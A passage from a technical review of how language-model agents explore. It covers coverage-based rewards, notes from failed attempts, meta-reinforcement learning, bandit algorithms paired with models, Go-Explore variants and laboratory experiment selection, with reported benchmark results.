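Training on tasks reduced the coverage of both Qwen models. For Qwen3-4B, the loss came almost entirely from ScienceWorld and the crafting game, since its household coverage fell only from 35.5% to 32.8%. Agents often stopped early. After task training, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an average of 7 to 12 steps of a possible 100. In one household, a model trained on tasks looked around once and declared that it was done.

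Stopping early doesn't explain every low score. Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both used almost all 100 steps in ScienceWorld, but Llama covered 33.7% of the checkpoints and Claude 89.3%. Claude's result also shows that a language model can cover most of the checkpoints, though it doesn't show which part of its training made the difference.

The weaker explorers' incomplete summaries slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate, possibly because they contained general assumptions instead of observed facts. The model that stopped after one look wrote that the room contained "various items", without naming any.

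### A reward for coverage

The researchers then used coverage as a reward. In exploration attempts, the model had no task and its reward was the share of checkpoints it found. In task attempts, its reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The main schedule used five task attempts for each exploration attempt and trained on both with GRPO.

Coverage gives partial credit, which makes it easier to learn from than a reward for success. The model learns nothing from a group of eight failed task attempts, but eight explorations will seldom all find the same share of checkpoints, so the procedure can reinforce the better explorations.

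The table shows average success rates in the three environments. Each agent either started the task directly or explored first and used its own summary.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, explored first | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, explored first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
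| Mixed | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Mixed training raised the success rate by 2.5 to 3.3 points even when the agent started the task without exploring first. Exploring first added about two more points, but models trained only on tasks gained nothing from it. The improvements are modest, and an agent that explores first also gets extra steps in the environment.

The proportion of exploration in training affected the results. In the household environment, Qwen3-4B did best on the mixed schedule with five task attempts per exploration attempt, scoring 90.5% directly and 92.7% after exploring. With ten task attempts per exploration attempt, it scored 87.9% and 91.0%. With five exploration attempts per task attempt, its scores fell to 79.5% and 73.2%, below those for task training alone. The researchers used these same scores to choose the schedule, so the household result may be slightly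 inflated.

In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% with task training to 24.9% with mixed training, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from 0% to 20.1%. In one task, the agents had to cool a mug and put it on a coffee machine. The agent trained only on tasks tried to cool the mug while standing away from the fridge and repeated the command until it ran out of steps. The agent with mixed training had learned while exploring that it had to stand next to an appliance to use it, and finished the task in seven steps.

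Mixed training also helped when the researchers moved objects, changed what an action required or added distracting objects. Agents that explored first lost the least performance after such changes. But exploration has to be thorough enough. When either kind of trained explorer took only ten steps, its summaries made an untrained Qwen3-4B do worse.

The coverage reward requires a complete list of what there is to find, which is available in a text game but not on an unfamiliar website. The agent doesn't need the list after training. The method also assumes that the agent can explore before it receives its task. In a large environment, the agent would have to choose what to explore based on the task, a problem that *Look Before You Leap* leaves to future work.

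### Notes from failed attempts

Another way to help an agent explore is to let it learn from written notes about its failures. In ordinary training, a failed attempt produces only a low score. Liu and colleagues instead had the model write a short tip after each attempt, for example that it had searched the kitchen and bathroom without finding a green bulb. A program stored the tips and included as many as ten relevant ones in the prompt for some later attempts. The agent could then look elsewhere, much as an agent at the lock can avoid repeating failed sequences if it has a record of them.

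The agent also received a novelty bonus of 1/n, where n is the number of similar situations it had seen. This bonus kept the agent's entropy from falling as far during training.

The method, EMPO², trains the model to eventually work without the tips. For some attempts made with tips, the program removes the tips from the prompt before updating the weights, so the model learns to repeat the successful actions without them. This resembles imitating a demonstrator who knows more than the model, and it carries the same risk. If a tip revealed where the red bulb was, the model might learn to go straight there without learning how to search for it.

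Liu and colleagues tested the trained model without tips on new versions of the ScienceWorld tasks. If the layout had changed, memorized locations alone would not have been enough. Scores range from −100 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged −61.3 before training, 33.2 after GRPO and 75.9 after EMPO². On an electrical task, GRPO scored 15.1 and EMPO² scored 94.3. On one paint-mixing task, EMPO² did not improve on GRPO, scoring 39.2 against 42.6.

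In online shopping, the success rate was 66.1% with GRPO and 76.9% with EMPO². Another training method, which doesn't use tips, reached 75.2%. That is 1.7 points below EMPO², well within the variation between runs. These figures measure success rather than coverage. The main comparison also changed the tips and the novelty bonus together, so it can't separate their effects.

### Rewarding what helps the next attempt

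Meta-reinforcement learning rewards an agent for its results over several attempts at the same task. Lin and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 models on five games. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method called LaMer, which gives the agent up to three attempts. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection and starts again from the same situation.

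The first attempt earns credit for rewards in the later ones:

$$G = g_1 + 0.6\, g_2 + 0.36\, g_3$$

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts. A failed first attempt earns a credit of 0.6 if the agent succeeds on the second. The factor of 0.6 also discourages needless delay, since an immediate success earns 1.

The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary training method in the study. Both used Qwen3-4B without its built-in reasoning mode.

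| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and online shopping, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better within three attempts, as we would expect from an agent that gives up some immediate reward for information. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the whole board is visible, so the gain must come from correcting mistakes, not from discovering hidden facts.

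The agent with ordinary training gained very little from extra attempts. Its Minesweeper success rate rose from 52% with one attempt to 55% with three. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of three would have succeeded 89% of the time. Some boards are harder than others, but such a small gain suggests that the agent mostly repeated its first approach. When Jiang and colleagues measured the variety of the agents' action sequences directly, they found that ordinary training reduced it more than LaMer did. The untrained model had the most variety and the lowest success rates.

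Some of the skill carried over to household tasks not used in training. The success rate for cooling an object and putting it away was 58.1% with ordinary training and 81.0% with LaMer. For finding and placing two objects, the rates were 36.0% and 50.2%.

Keeping only the agent's written reflections worked better than also keeping the full record of earlier attempts. In Minesweeper, it raised success within three attempts from 74.4% to 80.5%. As with the summaries in bandit problems, a shorter history may have made the useful information easier to find. LaMer took about twice as long to train as the ordinary method because each attempt depends on the one before it, so the attempts can't run in parallel.

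## Dividing exploration between a model and an algorithm

A developer can give part of the exploration to an ordinary program instead of changing the model's weights by training on reward. *EVOLvE* did this on a small scale by having a program calculate UCB values during play, but the model still made every choice, often badly. Other designs give the program more to do and use the model mainly for what it knows from text. Choosing how to divide the work requires knowing which parts a model does well.

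### Exploitation with complete data

Harris and Slivkins tested exploitation and exploration separately. GPT-5-mini made no errors in their exploitation test with five buttons, but the best button was the same in every round. They also tested models on a contextual bandit problem, in which the best option depends on information the agent sees before it chooses. In this test, the information was a list of numbers on a screen, which affected each button's reward. The history included the reward every button would have given in every past round, so the models only had to work out which button was best for the new numbers, without exploring.

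The comparison was linear regression, a standard statistical method that fits a straight-line relation between the numbers and each button's payoff. The true relation was a straight line, so regression was bound to do well. With five buttons, five numbers and 1,000 past rounds, regression did much better than GPT-4o, which chose correctly about 60% of the time at best, even when a program had condensed the history for it.

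A second task, in which the situation was a room described in words, suited regression less well. The rules had exceptions. For example, a key was worth using if there was a chest on the table, unless there was a bear in the room. A straight line can't represent such rules, and regression chose correctly only 70% of the time. It still beat GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o in every setting. In a film recommendation task with rewards from 0 to 5, regression averaged 4.06 and GPT-5.2 averaged 3.46. GPT-5.2 improved to 3.83 when its prompt contained only the ten past users most similar to the new one.

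The GPT-5 models could not run code in these tests. An agent that writes and runs its own regression might close the gap, although the ability to run code did not reliably help the older models. It improved GPT-4's choices in a small version of the number task, but GPT-4o with code did worse than any other configuration in the room task.

### A short list from the model

Harris and Slivkins gave the model a much smaller role in exploration. The program describes the task and asks the model for K candidates, such as ten films that a user might like. UCB1 then makes every choice from among those candidates, without further input from the model.

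The film task had 1,682 films and 1,000 rounds. UCB1 starts by trying every option once, so without a short list it would run out of rounds before trying every film. The model knew nothing about the user and had instructions to pick a varied set with at least one film the user would probably enjoy. The table shows the average reward per round, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 943 users.

| Source of the list | 10 films | 19 films |
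|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random films | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| One random film per genre | – | 0.62 |

Even these small models produced clearly better lists than random selection did. Longer lists helped the random method because they were more likely to include a good film, but they hurt Mistral-7B, probably because UCB1 had to use rounds on additional films that were mostly worse. Some of the models' advantage may come from picking films that nearly everyone likes, which takes useful knowledge but little searching. Telling the models to ignore popularity did not significantly change the rewards.

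Two other tasks had no fixed list of options. In one, GPT-4o read the abstract of a scientific paper and suggested titles, and a separate program measured how similar each suggestion was to the real title. This similarity was the reward. Across six fields of physics and mathematics, the average reward was 0.70 with a single suggestion and 0.74 with a list of five. The model's first guess therefore accounted for nearly all of the reward, and UCB1 added little. A method that chose among the titles of other papers received about 0.43, but it could not write a new title to fit the abstract.

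In the other task, the models suggested answers to open-ended questions such as "What is the purpose of art?", and the reward was each answer's similarity to a contrarian answer they hadn't seen. The models earned 0.5 to 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for random points in the space used to measure similarity. This is a very weak baseline because random points may not correspond to any sensible sentence. The film task is the best evidence for the design because every method chose from the same films.

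### When the best option is missing

UCB1 can't choose an option that the model left out. Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, split the regret of an agent with a restricted list into two parts. In the notation used earlier, with μ_list as the average reward of the best option on the list, the split is

$$R(T) = \underbrace{T\,(\mu^{*} - \mu_{\text{list}})}_{\text{missing option}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu_{\text{list}} - \mu(a_t)\right)}_{\text{learning within the list}}$$

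Suppose the best film for a user has an average reward of 0.9 and the best film on the list has 0.8. The agent loses at least 100 over 1,000 rounds and 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, however well it explores the list. Every such run counts as a suffix failure by the 2024 measure.

A longer list makes this loss less likely but increases the loss from learning which options are good. For Thompson sampling, Zhou and Mannor give a bound on this learning loss that grows with √(K T ln T), where K is the length of the list and T is the number of rounds. The bound for 1,000 options is ten times the bound for ten. The loss from a missing option grows faster with T than the learning loss does, so a short list that works well for 1,000 rounds may be a poor choice for 100,000.

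The agent could keep adding new candidates as it goes. *Accelerating Linear Bandits with Persistent Candidate Sets* (2026) studies an algorithm that keeps k of the K options as candidates and draws q others at random each round. This avoids a permanent loss, but the paper proves that the regret from limited access is still at least of order (K − k)/q, since the algorithm may take about that many rounds to draw the best option. A model that proposed better new candidates than random draws could shorten this delay, but Harris and Slivkins asked for candidates only at the start.

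### Posterior sampling in words

Some problems are hard to reduce to a list of options with an average reward for each. Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling to such problems by sampling a guess about how the whole task works. It normally represents beliefs about the task as probability distributions, which are hard to define when the task is described in words. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists written text as one substitute for these distributions.

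Arumugam and Griffiths, in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built an agent of this kind from three separate uses of a language model. One of their tasks was a lock with a code of three different digits, which allows 720 codes. After each digit, the agent learns whether it is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code or does not occur in it. Each attempt goes as follows:

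1. The model reads a text that states what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. From this it draws one plausible code.
2. A second call to the model enters digits as if that code were correct.
3. A third call reads the results and rewrites the text.

The program only fixes the order of these steps. None of the three prompts includes an instruction to explore. Exploration comes from the draw, as in Thompson sampling. With GPT-4o, this agent found the code in fewer attempts than agents that reflected on their failures or simply kept their full history. It also did better in Wordle, a word-guessing game with similar feedback. Even with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, the best of the other agents did not significantly outperform it there.

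On the five-button task from 2024, the result depended on the temperature of the first step. At temperatures of 1 or below, the draws tended to favour whichever button had succeeded most often, so the agent was often close to greedy. At 1.2, it explored much like Thompson sampling and had lower regret over 100 rounds, but the comparison used only 20 runs, which is too few to rank the two methods. A program can easily draw at random from a known distribution, so having a model do it adds little on a simple bandit problem.

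The design failed in RiverSwim, a small task in which actions have uncertain results. The agent starts at the downstream end of a river, where it can repeatedly collect a reward of 0.005. Swimming upstream succeeds only 35% of the time, but the reward at the far end is 1. With three positions in the river, GPT-4o's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of attempts, while the reasoning model o1-mini did about as well as ordinary posterior sampling. When Arumugam and Griffiths added a fourth position, o1-mini's regret also grew in proportion to the number of attempts.

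The failures came from two of the steps. The drawn guesses still included movements that were impossible in the river, even after many observations. When a guess was accurate, the model often planned badly and settled for the small reward. This second problem is a planning error because the agent had the information it needed, though it looks like early commitment.

Missing options also cause problems here. In a simulated customer-service task, the agent had 20 turns to ask questions or suggest a fix. GPT-4o first listed possible causes with a probability for each, but the list sometimes omitted the true cause. The agent did about as well as the others. It did far better when the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, without marking it as correct. This test helps show where the problem lies, but a real customer-service agent would not have a list guaranteed to include the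 true cause.

Posterior sampling also inherits a weakness from Thompson sampling, which chooses only actions that might be the best. Suppose one of ten buttons gives a reward of 1, the other nine give nothing, and an eleventh gives 1/(2n), where n is the number of the winning button. A reward of 1/14 from the eleventh button would show that button 7 is the winner. But the eleventh button is never the best, so posterior sampling never presses it.

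Arumugam and Griffiths tried a remedy in which the model estimates the expected loss of reward and the information gained for each action. A program then finds the mix of actions with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss to information gained. In ten runs, this agent pressed the eleventh button first and the winning button from then on.

### Choosing which states to return to

In posterior sampling, the agent starts each attempt from the beginning. The original Go-Explore instead returned to promising states and explored from there, but its designers had to write rules for what counted as promising. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses GPT-4 to make that judgement. The model chooses which saved state to return to, which actions to try from there, and which of the new states to save. The program stores the states, restores them on request and shows the model what it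 has already tried in each.

In a text game with a coin hidden in a maze of rooms, this agent was the only one tested that found the coin, and it nearly always took the shortest route. It picked rooms with unexplored exits and dropped rooms once it had explored all their exits. Lu and colleagues also replaced each of the model's decisions with a simpler rule, in 25 runs per game. The table shows success rates in a grid world, where the agent had to put one object next to another, and in a cooking game.

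| Version | Grid world | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes all three decisions | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of saved state | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state saved | 64% | 64% |
| All three changes | 4% | 0% |

The model's choice of actions mattered most. Its choice of which states to return to also helped, but in the cooking game the difference between 92% and 76% could be due to chance. The last row shows that returning to earlier states was not enough without sensible actions.

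*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) later tested the method on ten longer text games with GPT-4.1 mini and a budget of 1,000 steps. It compared the method with ReAct, an agent that reasons before each action, and with the paper's own method, GLoW. GLoW also returns to saved states, but it keeps its best playthroughs in full, has the model analyse where they got stuck, and makes several attempts from the same state before moving on. The table shows average scores over three runs in five of the games. XTX, a reinforcement learning method related to Go-Explore, used 800,000 steps.

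| Game | ReAct | Intelligent Go-Explore | GLoW | XTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 103.4 |
| Deephome | 11.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Ludicorp | 19.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| Enchanter | 46.7 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| Detective | 113.3 | 316.7 | 310.0 | 312.2 |

Intelligent Go-Explore scored higher than ReAct in six of the ten games, the same in two and lower in two. Some of its lead must come from the set-up, because ReAct started over every 50 steps and so never got more than 50 steps from the start. GLoW's gains in Zork1 and Ludicorp suggest that a list of saved states leaves out useful information about how the agent reached each state and why it could get no further.

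### A statistical tool for laboratory experiments

Restoring an earlier state in a laboratory takes resources, and every measurement uses up part of the measurement budget. In September 2026, Akke, Yang and colleagues tested models on seven published datasets in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. The tasks were to improve two proteins, two chemical reactions, a short peptide, a molecule for solar cells and a metal catalyst. Each dataset had between 301 and about 159,000 candidates. An agent had ten rounds and 30 to 100 measurements in total, which a program looked up in the dataset.

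The models were GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each ran without reasoning, with reasoning, and with reasoning plus a tool. The tool fits a statistical model to the measurements so far, predicts the value of every candidate and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It can then rank the candidates by a rule such as UCB. The language model chooses the rule and makes the final selection.

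No configuration beat the best statistical methods on average, although the language models did better on the solar-cell and peptide data. Without the tool, the models avoided uncertain candidates and stayed close to combinations they had already measured. The only statistical method that stayed as close makes a single random change to the best candidate so far. Yet 92% of the reasoning texts mentioned exploration, and the models usually tried at least some of the untested components they had named. Their stated intention to explore was almost unrelated to how unusual their selections were. Adding a sentence that told them to consider the whole space did not significantly change the variety of their selections, whereas a similar instruction had helped GPT-4.1 in the grid maps.

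Akke and colleagues attribute this to the measurements in the prompt, which they think keep the models near familiar candidates. The tool moved the selections about halfway towards those of uncertainty-seeking methods. When they also removed the past measurements from the prompt, so that the models could learn from them only through the tool, the selections became about as uncertainty-seeking as Thompson sampling's.

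This change also removed the option to filter candidates in the tool. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the measurements caused most of the effect and removing the filters caused very little. Part of the effect may occur simply because a model that sees only the tool's rankings has little else to follow. The additional exploration did not clearly improve the results. On a scale where random selection scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1, scores changed by −0.06 to +0.02 with full chemical names, and by −0.02 to +0.05 when the prompt disguised the task with unrelated words. With so few measurements, staying near a good candidate can work as well as searching widely.

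Disguising the task also showed that chemical knowledge did harm in one reaction, where the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) was CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 used this ligand in 48.5% of its selections when the names were disguised, but in only 5.6% when it saw the real names. With the real names, it used X-Phos, a much better-known ligand, in 63.3% of its selections. X-Phos appears 435 times in two large collections of pretraining text, while CgMe-PPh does not appear in either. This fits the idea that models neglect options that people rarely write about. Qwen3.5 showed a weaker version of the same pattern, but the other three models did not.

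### What each design requires

The table sets out how each design divides the work and what the task has to provide.

| Design | The model's part | The program's part | What the task must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list with UCB1 | Suggests options once | Makes every choice | Many trials of the same options, with a numerical reward each time |
| Posterior sampling | Writes down beliefs, draws a guess, acts on it and revises the beliefs | Fixes the order of the steps | Repeated feedback, and beliefs that fit into a text the model can keep accurate |
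| Intelligent Go-Explore | Picks states, actions and what to save | Stores and restores states | A way back to earlier states |
| Statistical tool | Makes the final selection | Predicts values and uncertainty | A complete set of candidates in numerical form, and a measurable result |

The short list can reduce an endless set of options, such as all possible titles, to a finite one, which the statistical tool needs from the start. In Wellocate, a list of untried candidates helped in a similar way, because the models didn't have to generate the candidates themselves.

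The short list is the only approach whose summary is certain to contain everything the algorithm needs, because UCB1 needs only counts and averages. Posterior sampling depends on a summary the model writes, and that summary was unreliable in the river task even with only four positions. Intelligent Go-Explore relies on the model to keep the right states, and GLoW's results suggest that the states alone are not enough.

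UCB1 and the statistical tool need a numerical reward. Intelligent Go-Explore can search for a long time without one because the model judges which discoveries are promising. But that judgement comes from the model's prior, which can steer a search away from the best option, as when GPT-5.4 neglected an obscure ligand.

Many practical tasks give an agent one attempt, no way to undo its actions and no score along the way. Posterior sampling comes closest to fitting these tasks because it can update its probabilities after every reply, as it did in the customer-service task. Its success there depended on whether the hypotheses the model generated before the conversation included the true cause.
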